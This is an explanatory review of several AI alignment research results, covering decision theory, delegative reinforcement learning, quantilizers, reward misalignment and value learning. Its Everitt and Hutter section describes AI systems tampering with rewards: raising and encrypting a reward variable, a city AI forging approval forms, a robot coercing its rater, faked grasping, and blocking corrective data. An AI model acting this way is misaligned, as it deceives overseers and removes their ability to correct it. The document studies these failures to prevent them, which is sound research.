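Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared the first two methods with earlier ones on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9. Payments between players did best, making safe improvements more common and larger. But they tended to make it harder to choose among the improvements, because each player wants the one that pays them most. The original bargaining problem can therefore return as a dispute over which improvement to use.

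Other work has examined which kinds of commitment are enough. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) is about promises that others can check after the fact. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), players delegate to computer programs that "renegotiate". When the programs would otherwise reach a wasteful outcome, they replace it with one that is better for both sides.

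### Newcomb's problem and prediction markets

Oesterheld's own award was for a post and a paper about which theory of decision-making an AI or an institution follows in practice. The standard test case for such theories is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent is shown a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice. The opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise.

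Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to consider how well things would probably go given that it had chosen each action:

- opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential agent therefore takes one box. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. The choice cannot change what is already in the box, so if p is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more. A causal agent takes both boxes, whatever p is.

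*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between maximising expected utility and never choosing an option that is worse in every case. The same disagreement arises whenever a choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the example of deciding whether to cooperate with one's twin.

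Philosophers still disagree about who is right. Evidential agents usually end up much richer in Newcomb's problem, but Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that this does not vindicate their theory, because the success does not carry over to other problems. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, also consider evidential decision theory flawed, but they do not think Newcomb's problem shows this, since some rival theories also recommend taking only one box.

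#### Why futarchy acts evidentially

Oesterheld's post applied this distinction to futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal for government by betting markets. According to LessWrong's page on futarchy, citizens vote on what to measure, and markets then estimate which policy would do best on that measure. Such a system might face Newcomb's problem, with money as the measure.

1. The system opens one market for taking one box and another for taking both. Each contract pays in proportion to the money received.
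2. If the system doesn't choose an option, it cancels all bets on that option and refunds the traders.
3. Traders therefore win or lose only if the system chooses the option they bet on. The most they should pay is the amount they expect given that choice, which is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.
4. The system chooses the option with the higher price and takes one box.

Step 3 is the same calculation an evidential agent makes. Even traders who would take both boxes themselves make it, because they are only forecasting. The conclusion follows if prices equal these conditional expectations, but it does not show that acting this way is wise.

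In ordinary decisions it can be a mistake. Suppose a company is equally likely to be healthy or in trouble, and replacing its chief executive would raise the share price by $5 in either case, from $70 to $75 if it is healthy or from $30 to $35 if it is in trouble. The board will learn the company's condition after the market closes. Traders expect it to replace the executive 90% of the time if the company is in trouble and 10% of the time if it is healthy. The price given replacement is then 0.9 × $35 + 0.1 × $75 = $39, and the price given no replacement is 0.9 × $70 + 0.1 × $30 = $66. Keeping the executive therefore looks better, although replacement would raise the share price in either case.

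*Prediction Markets are Confounded* had already made the general point in 2015, and *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* credits both it and Oesterheld. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson calls the problem "decision selection bias" and says he discussed it in 1999. Oesterheld's contribution was to connect the problem to a specific decision theory. One proposed remedy is to make a small share of decisions at random and settle bets only on those. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who couldn't foresee the random choice would be equally likely to fill the box either way, so the market would favour taking both boxes.

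#### Learning agents and their overseers

A learning system can end up in the same position without markets. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that repeating whatever has worked best so far leads to evidential decision theory, a result he describes as trivial to prove. An agent that faced Newcomb's problem many times would find that it averaged about $990,000 when it took one box and $11,000 when it took both.

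Oesterheld's prize-winning paper considers approval-directed agents, a design Christiano had proposed in which an agent tries to get the highest score from an overseer. The paper assumes that the score is the overseer's estimate of how much utility an action will bring. The agent relies on a decision theory to choose the action that will earn the highest score, and the overseer relies on one to work out the score. Which of the two theories determines the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer looks at.

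Suppose the overseer of an agent in Newcomb's problem sees only which boxes the agent takes. A causal overseer gives a higher score for taking both, and an evidential overseer gives a higher score for taking one. The action fixes the score, so causal and evidential agents both do what the overseer favours. If the overseer instead counts the money afterwards, the score depends on what the predictor did, and the agent's own decision theory determines the choice. A developer who wants an AI to follow a particular decision theory therefore has to know whether its overseer scores the action or the money. The result assumes an idealised agent that already maximises its score, and doesn't cover how a trained system would come to do so.

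### Trust through weaker reasoning

Mennen's first post proposes a solution to a variant of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The variant appeared on LessWrong in 2011, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) cites it. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it could simulate the predictor and learn the prediction before choosing. It would then treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed and take both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty.

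Mennen pointed out that the agent doesn't have to use all its computing power. If it trusted the predictor to get the answer right, it could let the predictor simulate it and then take one box. But the predictor knows that the agent's reasoning is sound, meaning that everything the agent proves is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own soundness. The predictor's system must therefore be stronger than the agent's, and the agent can't prove that the predictor's system is sound.

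In Mennen's solution, the predictor first commits to a weaker system that the agent can prove sound, then simulates the agent. The weaker system is enough because predicting that a program will do the same thing when it runs again takes very little logic. The agent simulates the predictor up to the moment of commitment, concludes that the prediction will be correct, and takes one box.

The solution requires a predictor that wants the agent to take one box, and a commitment early enough for the agent to simulate it. One reader welcomed the idea but asked how an agent would know when another agent was using a more limited system. Mennen did not present the solution as a formal theorem.

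The same method could let an agent trust its own successors. T is a basic theory of arithmetic, T+1 adds the assumption that T is sound, T+2 also assumes that T+1 is sound, and so on. An agent using T+10 can build a successor that uses T+9 and prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. That successor can build one that uses T+8, but the chain ends at T.

Mennen extended the chain with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. An agent that starts at the first infinite level can choose any finite level for its successor, such as the billionth, and starting at a higher level allows far longer chains. Every chain eventually ends, but Mennen thought "astronomically long" ones would be enough.

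Successors can also use earlier results without rechecking them. The agent labels each stored result with the level used to verify it, and a later version trusts any result labeled below its own level. For example, a successor at level 5 can accept a result verified at level 3, but a successor at level 2 can't.

Mennen's second post was about learning the goals of simple agents, for example by working out the rules of a game from an agent that plays it. A game is a convenient test because researchers already know the rules and can check the answer, which they can't do with human goals. Mowshowitz and colleagues called the proposal "a potentially good step for real world AI alignment". Mennen recalled first thinking of it at AI Summer Fellows 2017, a training programme held before the prize began, and developing it somewhat later.

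## Vanessa Kosoy's three prizes for learning theory

Vanessa Kosoy won all three of her prizes for work on learning theory, the mathematical study of how well an algorithm can learn and how much experience it needs. The organisers listed her affiliation as MIRI, so she was not new to the field.

The first award covered three posts on delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can let an advisor make some of its decisions. MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) names two of them, *Why Delegative RL Doesn't Work for Arbitrary Environments* and *More Precise Regret Bound for DRL*. The third was probably *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, which appeared in November 2017. Kosoy had introduced the method in October, shortly before the contest opened.

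### Irreversible mistakes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Theorists often measure its performance by regret, how much less reward it collects than the best policy would have. A good learner loses some reward while it tries things out, but its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as it gains experience.

In some environments no learner can achieve this. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) gives an example with two actions, a and b. The agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes a. If it ever takes b, it enters a state that Kosoy calls a trap, where it earns 0 forever whatever it does. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap. If it guesses, it loses 500 on average over 1,000 rounds and 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, so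 its regret per round never falls.

Most regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the environment has no traps or by dividing time into episodes. The episodic approach either resets the environment after each episode or compares the agent with the best policy from its current state. Without a reset, an agent already in a trap has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy noted that algorithms with episodic guarantees for a broad enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is unacceptable in surgery or in controlling a spacecraft, unless a simulation is accurate enough to train the algorithm safely.

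### Handing decisions to an advisor

Kosoy's solution gives the agent one more action, delegation. When the agent delegates, an advisor such as a human operator chooses what to do, and the agent observes the choice and the result.

In an earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the advisor knew the rewards, and the advisor had to choose the best action more often than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* lets the agent see the rewards and asks less of the advisor, who must meet two conditions in every state:

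- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run.
- The advisor takes an optimal action with a probability greater than some fixed number ε, such as 0.1.

An advisor can meet both conditions and still be bad at the task. If there are no traps, for example, even an advisor who chooses at random qualifies. An agent that delegated every decision could therefore do badly, so it has to learn from the advisor what is safe and then work out for itself what is best.

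The 2019 algorithm begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and gives them equal probability.

1. At the start of each time interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and plans to follow the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, the agent checks all the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor would never take that action in the current state according to any one of them, the agent delegates.
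3. After each observation, the agent updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

In the two-action example, one hypothesis is that *a* is safe and the advisor always takes it. The other is that *b* is safe and the advisor always takes it. Suppose the agent picks the first hypothesis and plans to take *a*. Under the second, the advisor would never take *a*, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes *a*, which rules out the second hypothesis, and from then on the agent takes *a* without help.

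Kosoy's guarantee depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If the agent values a reward n rounds away at γⁿ times its full value, its planning horizon is roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. For a long enough horizon, the bounds grow as follows:

- total regret: H^(3/4)
- number of delegations, with high probability: H^(1/4)

If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on total regret becomes 8 times as large, so the bound on average regret per round halves. The number of delegations doubles, so the advisor makes a smaller share of the decisions as the horizon grows.

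The bound also depends on the number of hypotheses, the number of actions, ε and the loss from ordinary mistakes. With 10 hypotheses, 10 actions and ε = 0.1, the worst-case bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about 46 million rounds. This calculation uses optimistic values: 1 for the theorem's unspecified constant and almost no loss from ordinary mistakes. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the work is purely theoretical and doesn't test this.

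When they made the award, Mowshowitz and colleagues said that bounds for "agents that learn goals from each other" were obviously important. That description fits the earlier version better, because in the winning posts the agent can already see its rewards and learns from the advisor which actions are safe.

#### What the advisor can't do

Kosoy concedes in the October post that its requirement is unrealistic for people, because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. People would most want an AI to prevent the catastrophes they could not prevent themselves. In *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, Kosoy therefore divided states into safe, dangerous and corrupt ones. A catastrophe may happen at any step in a dangerous state, and neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable in a corrupt state. The advisor now has to avoid all long-term losses only in safe states.

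In her example, disaster can happen at any step until someone enters the right code of n binary digits. The advisor recognises the right code but searches for it by adding and deleting digits at random. Suppose n is 40 and the chance of disaster at each step is 1/n⁵, or about 1 in 100 million. A random search takes on the order of a trillion (2⁴⁰) steps, so disaster is almost certain. Someone who knew the code would need about 40 steps, with a total risk of about 1 in 2.6 million.

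The agent has a short list of candidate codes, so it can go straight to one and let the advisor decide whether to enter it. Kosoy compared this to Christiano's approval-directed agents, since the advisor approves or rejects a plan they could not have found alone. She proved that the agent's risk of disaster shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of digits in the code. Ignoring constants, this bound falls slowly, from 0.4 for a 40-digit code to 0.1 for a 10,000-digit code.

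In another winning post, Kosoy showed that delegation fails in some environments with unlimited memory. In the post's example, the right action is a in one world and b in the other. The agent takes the two actions as often as it likes and then commits. If it prepared for 1,000 rounds, it receives rewards over the next 1,000, at a rate equal to the share of its preparation spent on the right action. Each wrong choice loses only one reward, so an advisor who avoids large losses may still choose between a and b by tossing a coin. The agent then learns nothing from watching the advisor and can expect to collect only about 500 of the 1,000 rewards. It can tell which action was right only once the rewards arrive, when it is too late to change anything.

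A commenter later pointed out a weakness in the 2019 algorithm, which treats an action as safe if the advisor has any chance of taking it under every remaining hypothesis. If the advisor had a one-in-a-billion chance of entering some trap, nothing would limit the agent's chance of entering it. Kosoy's definition excludes such advisors, but real people make rare mistakes. She thought a better version would tolerate a low rate of error and use ideas from quantilization to keep the agent's behaviour close to the advisor's.

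### Quantilal control

A quantilizer is an agent that limits how hard it optimises. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in 2015, and Garrabrant listed it as a remedy for extremal Goodhart. Its designers choose a distribution of actions they trust, such as the actions people would normally take. The quantilizer ranks these actions by estimated utility, keeps the best fraction q and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

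If p(a) is the original probability of action a, its new probability is either 0 or, at most, p(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (expected cost of the trusted distribution)/q.

Expected cost can therefore rise at most 1/q-fold, and the designers don't need to know which actions are costly.

Suppose people are equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions, and one causes a disaster with a cost of 1. The baseline cost is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten actions with the highest estimated utility. If the disastrous action is one of the ten, the expected cost is 0.1, which equals the bound. An agent that always took the top-ranked action might cause the disaster every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would behave the same way, because it would have only one action to choose from.

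Kosoy's round-two post, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, extends the idea to sequences of decisions. A finite Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each state and a rule giving the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action.

Long sequences of decisions are a problem for the simple method. An agent that quantilized ten decisions separately with q = 0.01 could make a particular sequence up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Taylor had already studied repeated decisions that don't affect one another, but in an MDP each decision changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one.

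Kosoy assumed that the hidden costs, like the rewards, belong to states and add up over time. What matters then is the share of time the agent spends in each state, with later rounds counting for less. A policy is "quantilal" if it maximises

expected reward − η × (largest ratio, over all states, of time spent under the new policy to time spent under the trusted one).

The number η sets how cautious the agent is. The ratio is the highest average cost the new policy could have if costs average no more than 1 under the trusted policy. In that worst case, all the cost falls on the state whose share of time has grown the most proportionally. Suppose the trusted policy spends 2% of its time in that state and the new one spends 10%. The state can cost up to 50, since 0.02 × 50 = 1. The new policy's average cost would then be 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is also the ratio of 10% to 2%.

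Kosoy proved that, with her standard way of discounting later rewards, a quantilal policy needs to depend only on the current state. The same is true of ordinary optimal policies, but a quantilal policy may also have to choose actions at random. She gave an algorithm that approximates a quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Her follow-up, *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), showed that an exact solution can also be found in polynomial time.

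These results apply only when the agent already knows the MDP. Kosoy planned to combine them with delegation so that the agent would learn the trusted policy by watching its advisor. The advisor could then have a small chance of falling into a trap, and the regret bound would include a term for that chance.

More recent work shows why learning the trusted policy is risky. Developers of leading language models already use a related safeguard, a KL penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version trained only to predict text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this safeguard can fail when the trusted policy is a Bayesian imitation of someone. The quantilizer's bound has a similar weakness. If a person would never take some harmful action but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it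 10% of the time.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's third award was for an essay, *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, which contains no new theorems. Mowshowitz and Slepnev found it "much more accessible than previous writing on this topic". Her earlier posts had consisted mostly of definitions and proofs. The judges most valued her explanation of why she was working on these problems, which was concrete enough for people to disagree with her. She later said that the essay might not exist without the prize.

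Kosoy argued that alignment needs a rigorous mathematical theory because people may have only one chance to get it right. Experiments with weaker AI are useful, but without a theory it is hard to know whether the results will hold for stronger systems. A regret bound, which guarantees that an agent collects nearly all the available reward, could provide part of that assurance. If the reward reflects what people want, the bound also guarantees that the agent does nearly what they want.

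Kosoy did not expect to prove everything, because researchers would have to estimate some facts about people and the physical world, with cautious margins for error. Designers could use unproven shortcuts if a failure would only make the AI less capable. Testing would add further protection.

The plan also requires that a useful theory of intelligence exists. Kosoy acknowledged that nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but she thought intelligence was a more natural concept. Humans evolved in one environment and then solved very different problems, including landing on the Moon. One reader replied that the human brain looked like a heap of tricks found by trial and error. Kosoy answered that it might still have a simple core surrounded by clutter.

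Her main open problems were:

- Defining intelligence for agents that are simpler than their surroundings. AIXI, a well-known model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment, so traps rule out any useful regret bound. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so its hypotheses leave out worlds that contain other agents like it.
- Learning what people value from their imperfect behaviour. Someone who refuses to bet $100 on beating Garry Kasparov at chess may expect to lose, but an AI that could win might conclude that the person doesn't want money. Kosoy suggested that the AI also offer advice and observe which advice people find useful.
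- Guarding against "daemons", harmful agents that an AI might simulate in the course of its own reasoning. Kosoy hoped that delegation would help, because the AI would consult its advisor whenever a daemon's false picture of the world led to a different action from the true one.
- Understanding self-improvement. An AI could treat dangerous changes to itself as traps and ask its advisor to approve each change. Kosoy gave this problem low priority.

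#### Objections

Taylor questioned where a suitable advisor would come from. A person may act sensibly when working alone but not in a situation the AI has created. For example, an AI halfway through building a nuclear reactor might hand control to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors.

Kosoy accepted this as a real problem and proposed that advisors keep a diary of their reasoning. An AI that learned safe behaviour from them would keep one too, and so would explain the reactor before building it. Taylor thought this was essentially the same as requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy said the advantage was that transparency would come from the learning method rather than a separate technique, but she had not yet analysed the idea formally.

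They also disagreed about how humanity has avoided traps so far. Kosoy suggested that the world may be fairly forgiving, since a small group can rarely destroy everyone. Taylor replied that people dealt with nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals by thinking ahead. An agent that picks hypotheses at random might give a 5% probability to the idea that nuclear war is beneficial, and would start a war in 5% of its learning intervals. Kosoy expected the agent to discard that hypothesis before acting on it, but had only a rough idea of how to prove this.

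Taylor preferred an agent with well-chosen starting beliefs but no guarantee across many environments. Kosoy answered that such an agent might never correct a mistaken fear. If it believed that raising its left arm could send it to hell, it would never raise the arm and find out otherwise.

Another critic thought that a safety proof would rest on assumptions about things too complicated to describe well, and wanted a mathematical definition of safety that did not pass the problem on to something else. Kosoy had pointed to the central role of theory in science, but the critic replied that physics mainly describes observations and needs fewer such assumptions. A reader of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* similarly noted that one of her schemes needs people to estimate their chances of success accurately. The delegation theorem has the same serious limitation, because it can't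 show that a real operator meets its two conditions.

The theory also doesn't yet cover the neural networks that companies train. In the same discussion, Kosoy claimed that deep reinforcement learning satisfies regret bounds, but that nobody yet knows how to describe which environments the bounds cover or how quickly regret falls. Her evidence included a result on three-layer networks, which is far from a bound for a modern system.

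### Later work and the ALTER prize

The main development since 2018 has been infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every complete description of the world. An infra-Bayesian agent can use an incomplete description, in the form of a set of possible probability distributions, and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, but there may be no black balls at all, so the agent bets on red rather than black. Similarly, an agent can plan for a world too complex to model in full by describing only the parts it understands. The 2018 essay already contained the basic idea as a way to handle agents simpler than their surroundings.

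By 2023, Kosoy had used this theory to outline Physicalist Superimitation, her method for getting an AI to learn and act on its user's values. Much of the later work has returned to regret bounds. In a master's thesis, Kosoy derived them for infra-Bayesian bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Appel was first author of a joint paper with bounds for a wider class of decisions. Kosoy has also taught the subject to scholars at MATS, a research training programme.

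The programme remains small. Shallow Review, an online survey of alignment research, lists six papers under it. One supporter thought it would become more important if companies automated alignment research, because somebody would have to decide which problems the AIs should solve. *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, by Petillo, is a fairly gentle introduction for people without the mathematics. Petillo makes a similar case for precision, on the grounds that informal arguments about whether an AI has "goals" tend to end in a clash of intuitions.

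Kosoy later used a prize to look for people who could join the work. On behalf of the research organisation ALTER, she offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before October 1, 2023. Individuals or teams could submit a paper or a series of posts, which had to advance the mathematical theory of one of the listed topics. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and a panel would score each out of 16. The main prize would be paid only if a finalist scored at least 12, whereas the AI Alignment Prize had a guaranteed minimum.

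Winners could also be considered for a research job at ALTER, though ALTER did not guarantee one. Kosoy said hiring was her main reason for holding the contest. She offered comments on well-written research proposals but no mentoring, partly because she wanted to find researchers who needed little guidance. ALTER's announcement marks submissions as closed but does not name a winner.

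## Prizes for work on learned rewards, human values and correction

Kosoy's regret bounds help people only if the reward reflects what they want. Four other awards went to work on how an AI could learn what people want and what should happen if it gets this wrong. In round two, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won first prize for a general account of how rewards fail, and Stuart Armstrong of FHI won third prize, mainly for a way to handle contradictory values. In round four, Ryan Carey won an award for a post about correcting an AI, and Wei Dai won another for two posts about how AI could damage the values of the people who correct it.

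### Everitt and Hutter's model of misalignment

Everitt worked at the Australian National University and DeepMind, and Hutter at the university. The judges liked their detailed and rigorous list of possible sources of misalignment, although one reader objected to a prize for a 67-page paper that was already in the works. The pair revised it that June. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe an agent that never sees the true state of the world, only observations and rewards. It assigns a probability to each environment it might be in and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. For a reinforcement learner,

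utility = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards and γ discounts later ones, as in Kosoy's bounds.

The human designer also has a utility function, but it depends on what actually happens in the world. Everitt and Hutter define misalignment as the expected gap between the two functions, given how the agent really behaves and with both on the same scale. They prove that

value to the human ≥ agent's success by its own standard − misalignment.

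If the agent achieves 2 by its own standard and the gap is 0.5, the human gets at least 1.5. If the gap is 3, the guaranteed minimum drops to −1. The human may do better than the minimum, and Everitt and Hutter thought this happened with most AI systems at the time, which had poor goals but too little ability to pursue them to the extreme.

To find sources of misalignment, they draw a diagram of everything that affects the reward. They then ask whether each part could be wrong or misleading, and whether the agent could change it. They did this for three arrangements: designers write the reward function in advance, a person hands out rewards directly, or a "reward predictor" keeps learning a reward function from what people tell it. Their examples include:

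- **Reward signal:** a program that maintains a computer system finds the variable that stores its reward, raises it, and encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it.
- **Reward function:** an agent playing a boat-racing game goes round in a small circle collecting points instead of finishing the race.
- **Agent's observations:** a surveillance system rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras.
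- **Person giving rewards:** a household robot breaks one of its owner's vinyl records whenever it gets less than the maximum reward.
- **Person's observations:** a robot that should grasp an object puts its hand where it only looks as if it is holding it.
- **Training data:** a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a leading question, and the answer is "paper clips".

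The boat and the grasping robot were real, and the others are hypothetical.

#### A city government that approves of itself

In one of the hypothetical cases, a city lets an AI called AIgov manage its water, electricity, traffic and public funding. Residents state their preferences through a web form, and a reward predictor learns from them. AIgov then discovers that it can fill in the form itself as often as it likes, and it approves all its own actions, including filling in the form.

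AIgov might not even need the form, because an agent that maximises its future rewards could overwrite the reward directly. Everitt and Hutter's remedy is "simulation optimization", in which the agent imagines the future that a plan would produce and scores it with its current reward function. A plan to overwrite the reward then gains nothing, because the current function would give the resulting neglected city a low score.

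The forged forms are harder to deal with, because the reward predictor is supposed to change as data comes in. Suppose it rates a plan to fund schools at 0.7 and a plan to forge forms at 0.1, but would rate the second plan at 1.0 after training on the forged forms. AIgov's choice depends on which data the predictor uses to judge each plan.

| Design | Data used to judge a plan | Funding schools | Forging forms |
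|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Data received so far | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Dynamic | Data so far, plus what the plan would produce | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual | Data that some default policy would have produced | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Only the dynamic design leads AIgov to forge. But the stationary design has a different weakness, because the agent takes no account of being corrected later. If AIgov knew that residents objected to stealing but the predictor had not yet learned this, AIgov would steal until the predictor learned it. A stationary agent that also tried to protect its current goals would have a reason to stop residents from sending more data.

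The counterfactual design avoids both problems, but it needs a default policy that would produce useful data. Everitt and Hutter compared it to Christiano's approval-directed agents, which seek the approval someone would give after long thought, even though nobody will do that thinking.

They also found two ways to repair the dynamic design. One is to make the agent and the predictor a single Bayesian reasoner. Such an agent knows that it forged the forms, so it learns nothing about the residents from them, but full Bayesian reasoning usually requires too much computation. The other is to forbid any plan that would predictably shift the predictor's beliefs. If the predictor now gives a 1% probability to "residents approve of everything" and AIgov expects a plan to raise this to 99%, the plan is forbidden. In some cases, every plan may be forbidden.

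These designs remove the incentive to forge forms as a way to influence the predictor. AIgov could still forge them by accident. If a software fault duplicated some approvals and the predictor counted them as real, that might lead AIgov to cause the fault again.

Everitt and Hutter's answer is "decoupled" data, which includes information about situations other than the present one. If the predictor receives only a rating of the present situation, it can't distinguish a well-run city from a badly run one with forged approvals. But if residents also compared past years or said what they think of a city whose government fills in its own forms, the predictor could check the sources against each other. Everitt and others had shown earlier that a predictor can learn the true utility function from sufficiently rich decoupled data, even if some of the data is corrupt. How rich the data must be in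 practice remained open.

#### Objections and later versions

A reader posted detailed notes under the prize results, including an objection to the definition of misalignment, which compares two utility functions under the same policy. The reader thought it should instead compare the policies that each function would lead an agent to choose. Two functions can assign the same value to everything the agent does now but favor different alternatives.

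The reader's strongest objection was that decoupled data doesn't solve the problem of induction. People can describe some situations an AI has never seen, but not all of them, and the AI must still guess how their preferences extend to the rest. It might faithfully pursue a value function that fits all the data but is still wrong, so the reader hesitated to call any of the designs aligned. The counterfactual design had a further problem if its default policy was to do nothing, because the agent would then base its idea of normal life on a world in which programmers were trying to find out why it had stopped working.

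Everitt thanked the reader and promised an update within a few weeks. The June version claims only that the designs have "seemingly manageable misalignment problems". It suggests a random or information-seeking default policy instead of an idle one, but does not solve the induction problem. In 2019 Everitt and Hutter replaced the report with *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which analyses the same kinds of failure using causal influence diagrams.

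The third arrangement became the most important in practice. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, including Everitt, built a research programme around it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They argued that users often understand what they want only implicitly, so an AI should learn the reward function from them. Companies now train language models this way. The extremal failure that Gao and colleagues suspected would be an instance of the reader's induction problem.

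Bayesian reasoning has not removed this difficulty. Cohen and colleagues, including Hutter, explain why a Bayesian imitation of a person is a weak safeguard. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitation has too little information to rule out actions the person would never take. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward also tend to be simple, and simple behaviour is especially hard for a Bayesian learner to rule out. An agent seeking reward can exploit both weaknesses.

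### Armstrong on contradictory values

Everitt and Hutter's model gives the human one true utility function. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), Armstrong tried to work without that assumption, because people's values contradict each other and change over time, and people have no opinion on many questions until someone asks. He wanted an AI to turn one person's values into a single reward function. The function only had to be "adequate", meaning that it should not lead to disaster by the person's current standards and that any strong value should have a strong influence unless the person's other values opposed it. He thought earlier attempts had been too elegant. Hedonic utilitarianism, for example, gives a complete answer by ignoring most of what people care about.

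In Armstrong's scheme, the AI estimates two numbers for each statement a person might accept. The weight is how strongly the person accepts it. The endorsement is how far the statement approves or disapproves of a particular reward. Then

strength of a reward = sum of (weight × endorsement) over all statements, or 0 if the sum is negative.

Armstrong's example is someone who likes bacon and wants to be slim. Suppose "I like eating bacon" has a weight of 0.6 and "I want to keep slim" has 0.8, and each counts fully toward its own reward. The person also accepts "I'm not worried about my weight" with a weight of 0.3, which counts against the slimness reward. The bacon reward then has a strength of 0.6, and the slimness reward has 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the third statement had a weight of 0.9, the slimness reward would have a strength of 0 rather than −0.1, because not caring about one's weight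 is different from wanting to be fat.

#### Opinions that people haven't formed yet

Now suppose free, harmless liposuction becomes available. The person could eat bacon all the time and stay slim, for a total of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Eating bacon without the operation scores only 0.6, unless the person also values avoiding liposuction, which they have never thought about.

A person's opinion of the operation may depend on how someone describes it. If they first hear that it lets "lazy people cheat", they might value avoiding it at 0.8. Refusing it then scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and is the better choice. If they hear that "efficient people can optimise", they may not mind it at all, and having the operation is better. An AI that chose the description would therefore in effect decide which option is better.

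Armstrong proposed averaging the opinions a person would form in futures where they thought about the question without undue influence from the AI. If the two descriptions were equally likely, the average strength would be 0.4, and the operation would win by 1.1 to 1.0. The method can also catch mistakes. If someone wants to be slim only because they expect it to make them happy, the AI could predict how they would react to being slim and still unhappy. But the post does not define which futures are free of undue influence, a problem Armstrong called critical and left for later.

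Values can also refer to other values. Suppose "short-term values are less important" has a weight of 0.5 and counts fully against the bacon statement. Armstrong puts the statements in every possible order and lets each one adjust only those after it. The bacon statement's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.1 if the general principle comes first and stays at 0.6 if the principle comes second, for an average of 0.35. The method avoids circular reasoning, though Armstrong offered no deeper justification for it. One reader proposed arranging values in levels instead, so that each level could judge only the level below.

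Some values did not fit the scheme. A person might object on principle to an AI telling them what they want, and so reject any answer it gave. Averaging could also leave people dissatisfied. In the liposuction example, the AI acts on a strength of 0.4, but the person ends up with a strength of either 0.8 or 0. If the person wanted the AI to agree with them, the AI would have a reason to push their opinion towards its own estimate.

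#### Goals and irrationality

The most serious criticism was about where the weights would come from. A commenter imagined "simple John", who has no values and chooses at random between sleeping, collecting flowers and killing cats. The commenter asked whether the AI would recognise this or invent values to explain what John does.

Armstrong replied that nobody can infer an irrational agent's values without making assumptions. He and Sören Mindermann had proved this in 2017. Behaviour is the product of a person's goals and the way they make decisions, and an observer sees only the result. For example, someone who always chooses tea over coffee might

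- prefer tea and always choose what they prefer;
- prefer coffee and always choose what they like least;
- have no preference and pick tea out of habit.

More observations don't help, because any behaviour fits an artificial goal that gives 1 point for doing exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else. A perfectly rational agent with that goal would behave just like the person. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because the artificial ones are about as simple as any other.

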